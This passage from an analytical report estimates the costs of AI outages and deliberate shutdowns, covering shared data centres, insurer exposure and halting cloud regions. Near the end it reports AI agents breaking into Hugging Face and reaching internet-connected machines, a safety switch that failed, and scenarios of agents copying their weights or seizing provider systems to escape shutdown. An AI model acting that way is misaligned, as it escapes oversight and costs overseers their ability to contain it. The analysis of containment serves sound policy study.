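Competitors may have failed together because they shared a data centre, which would be more troubling. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, traced its outage to its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners", the companies that rent computing from it. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic signed a deal this year to lease computing from SpaceXAI, and that Claude's errors began at about the same time as Grok's. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, but according to Xinhua, public information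 doesn't confirm that the outages had the same cause.

If they did, a company that used Grok as its backup for Claude was relying on one data centre for both. Notebookcheck (2026) says more generally that two subscriptions protect a user only if they don't depend on the same things. Shared buildings also complicate a deliberate shutdown, because an authority that cut the power to a data centre to stop one company's model could also stop part of a competitor's service that it was counting on as a substitute.

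Earlier data are more reassuring. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between the outages of different providers and concluded that users could keep one provider as a backup for another. But in their counts, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days (24%) when Claude had one, compared with 11% of days overall. The excess is only about four days, and part of it may be because both services fail more often on weekdays. Outages on the same day can also be hours apart. The counts are too small to rule out a modest link between providers, and they end two years before the Memphis outage.

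Shared infrastructure deserves attention because a fault in a rented data centre can affect every tenant, whereas a configuration mistake at one company usually affects only that company. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs models, and operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) finds that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in the Microsoft services that run language models.

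During a deliberate halt of all frontier inference, the data centres would still be working, unlike in the September outages. Providers could use the same chips to run smaller models that the order allowed. Small models generally need fewer chips for each request, so there could be enough capacity for everyone, and the loss would come from lower-quality output. Customers who use AI to sort emails might notice little difference, but those who use it for difficult programming might lose most of the benefit.

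Some people could also run a model on their own machines, which requires no spare capacity at any provider. Notebookcheck reports that Muse Glimmer, a free model from Meta, runs on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, and that an even smaller model fits on an iPhone. The site adds that local models can't match the quality of large cloud models.

Individual Americans would lose at most about $500 million a day, the surveyed value of all AI tools, because they would still have smaller models. The survey doesn't cover what businesses would lose, and estimating that would require finding out what they use the models for.

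### What insurers can see of the dependence

Insurers have begun to ask this question because a failure at one AI developer could lead many policyholders to claim at once. In April 2026, CyberCube warned that insured companies depend on the same few dominant providers, according to Insurance Times' *Dependencies on a small number of dominant providers* (2026). On 1 September, CyberCube (2026) published a framework for classifying losses from AI.

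The framework that Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum set out in *Machine State of Mind* treats AI suppliers as single points of failure. They observe that a handful of models, and the software that connects them to other systems, now support thousands of organisations. Their examples of how one fault could spread include an outage at Anthropic, a flawed version of a model that many companies use, and a shared data source that someone has tampered with.

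Laux and colleagues put outages in the same category as cases where a developer discontinues a model or an authority revokes it, and cite the suspension of Fable as an example. This category is useful for counting potential claimants, because any of these events can cut off all of a model's users at the same time. But the losses need to be estimated differently, because customers wait out a short outage but switch models after a revocation.

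A larger problem is that insurers can't see how much work depends on a model. An outside scan can establish that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show whether it uses Claude to polish marketing emails or to decide which insurance claims to pay. *Cloud Down* assumed that every customer of a failed cloud provider stopped work. Assuming the same of a halted AI developer's customers could make the estimate far too high.

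Laux and colleagues list questions that an insurer would need to ask, such as how widely a company has installed AI, which other systems it has connected to it, and whether AI assists its staff or replaces them. The last question bears most directly on substitution, because staff who still do the work with AI's help can carry on without it. A questionnaire may soon be out of date, so Laux and colleagues recommend observing companies more often from the inside, with their consent. CyberCube's point about outside scans is sound, although it has a commercial interest in more detailed analysis. A complete list of the companies that use a model would not be enough to calculate V, the daily value of the work that depends on the model.

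Insurance payouts won't fill the gap soon either. Laux and colleagues warn that a company whose use of AI harms only itself may not be insured for that loss, and that many policies don't mention AI. A costly model withdrawal could therefore produce only a small insured loss, as the AWS outage did, though for a different reason.

### When the infrastructure has to go off

At every scope so far, somebody can identify the model or the kind of work to be halted. That might not be possible if copies of a model's weights left the developer and ran on machines rented in ordinary customers' names. Disabling the developer's endpoint would not stop the copies, because they would not use it. The cloud provider would have to work out which of its rented machines were running them. From outside, a copy might look much like a company's lawful model, and encryption can prevent a provider from inspecting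 its customers' work. If the provider could not tell them apart, it would have to switch off every machine that might be running a copy.

Even then, the shutdown might not need to cause a full cloud outage. A large model runs very slowly without AI chips, and a provider knows which of its machines have them. The provider could switch off those machines in a region and leave the ordinary servers, databases and networks running, so airline check-in and payroll would continue. Customers would lose AI services in that region and other work that uses the same chips, such as scientific simulations. A loss estimate based on a regional cloud outage would be much too high.

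Estimates of cloud outage costs become appropriate when the provider can't separate the machines running the model from the rest of its cloud. This could happen if the model is small enough to run adequately on ordinary processors, or if an agent has gained control of the systems the provider uses to manage its machines, so that the provider can no longer trust its own records of what is running where. The authority might then have to shut down whole regions or disconnect them from the network. Databases, logins and payments would stop along with AI, causing losses that halting one model would avoid. For a shutdown lasting several days, *Cloud Down*'s range of $6.9–14.7 billion for American businesses would be the right kind of figure, although the estimate is now eight years old.

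A deliberate shutdown could cost more than an accident of the same length. If copies of the model might be anywhere, an authority would have to switch off even the backup regions and providers that customers would use in an accident. Restarting also takes time. In October 2025 AWS restored the missing database address after about two and a half hours, but needed about 12 more hours to get everything working. A provider restarting many regions would first have to check each one for surviving copies.

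In the earlier example, a one-day outage affected $1,000,000 of business, and companies lost $450,000 after keeping 10% of the work going and recapturing half of the rest. Suppose a deliberate shutdown affects the same amount of business each day for five days, and without their backups the companies keep only 5% of the work going and recapture a fifth of the rest. They would lose $3.8 million, about 70% more than five times the one-day loss. These figures are also invented, but substitution and recapture would probably both be lower in a long shutdown of several providers.

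An authority could reduce the loss by exempting hospitals, or by searching one region at a time while customers moved their work elsewhere. But a gradual shutdown would also give the copies time to move, so the advance warning that makes power cuts and model retirements cheaper could make this shutdown fail. The authority would have to weigh that risk against the extra damage from a sudden halt.

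In his paper for RAND, Vermeer considers shutting down the global internet. Doing that, or shutting down parts of the electrical grid, would also stop services that don't run in the cloud, so even a loss estimate for an outage at the largest cloud provider would be too low.

The known responses to incidents in 2026 were much narrower. Laux and colleagues report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had reached other OpenAI computers and then a machine with internet access. But OpenAI responded by pausing inference in its research clusters, and Help Net Security describes no shutdown of a cloud region or public network. An agent can act on computers around the world while its model runs in one place, and stopping the model there stops the agent. This no longer works once a person or the agent itself has copied the model's weights elsewhere.

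The cost of containing an AI system may therefore depend on how quickly its operator reacts. In August OpenAI said it expected its teams to pause any activity that appeared to cross a critical security boundary unless they could dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. In the September incident, the automatic safety switch didn't work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI could still end the incident by halting a single training run.
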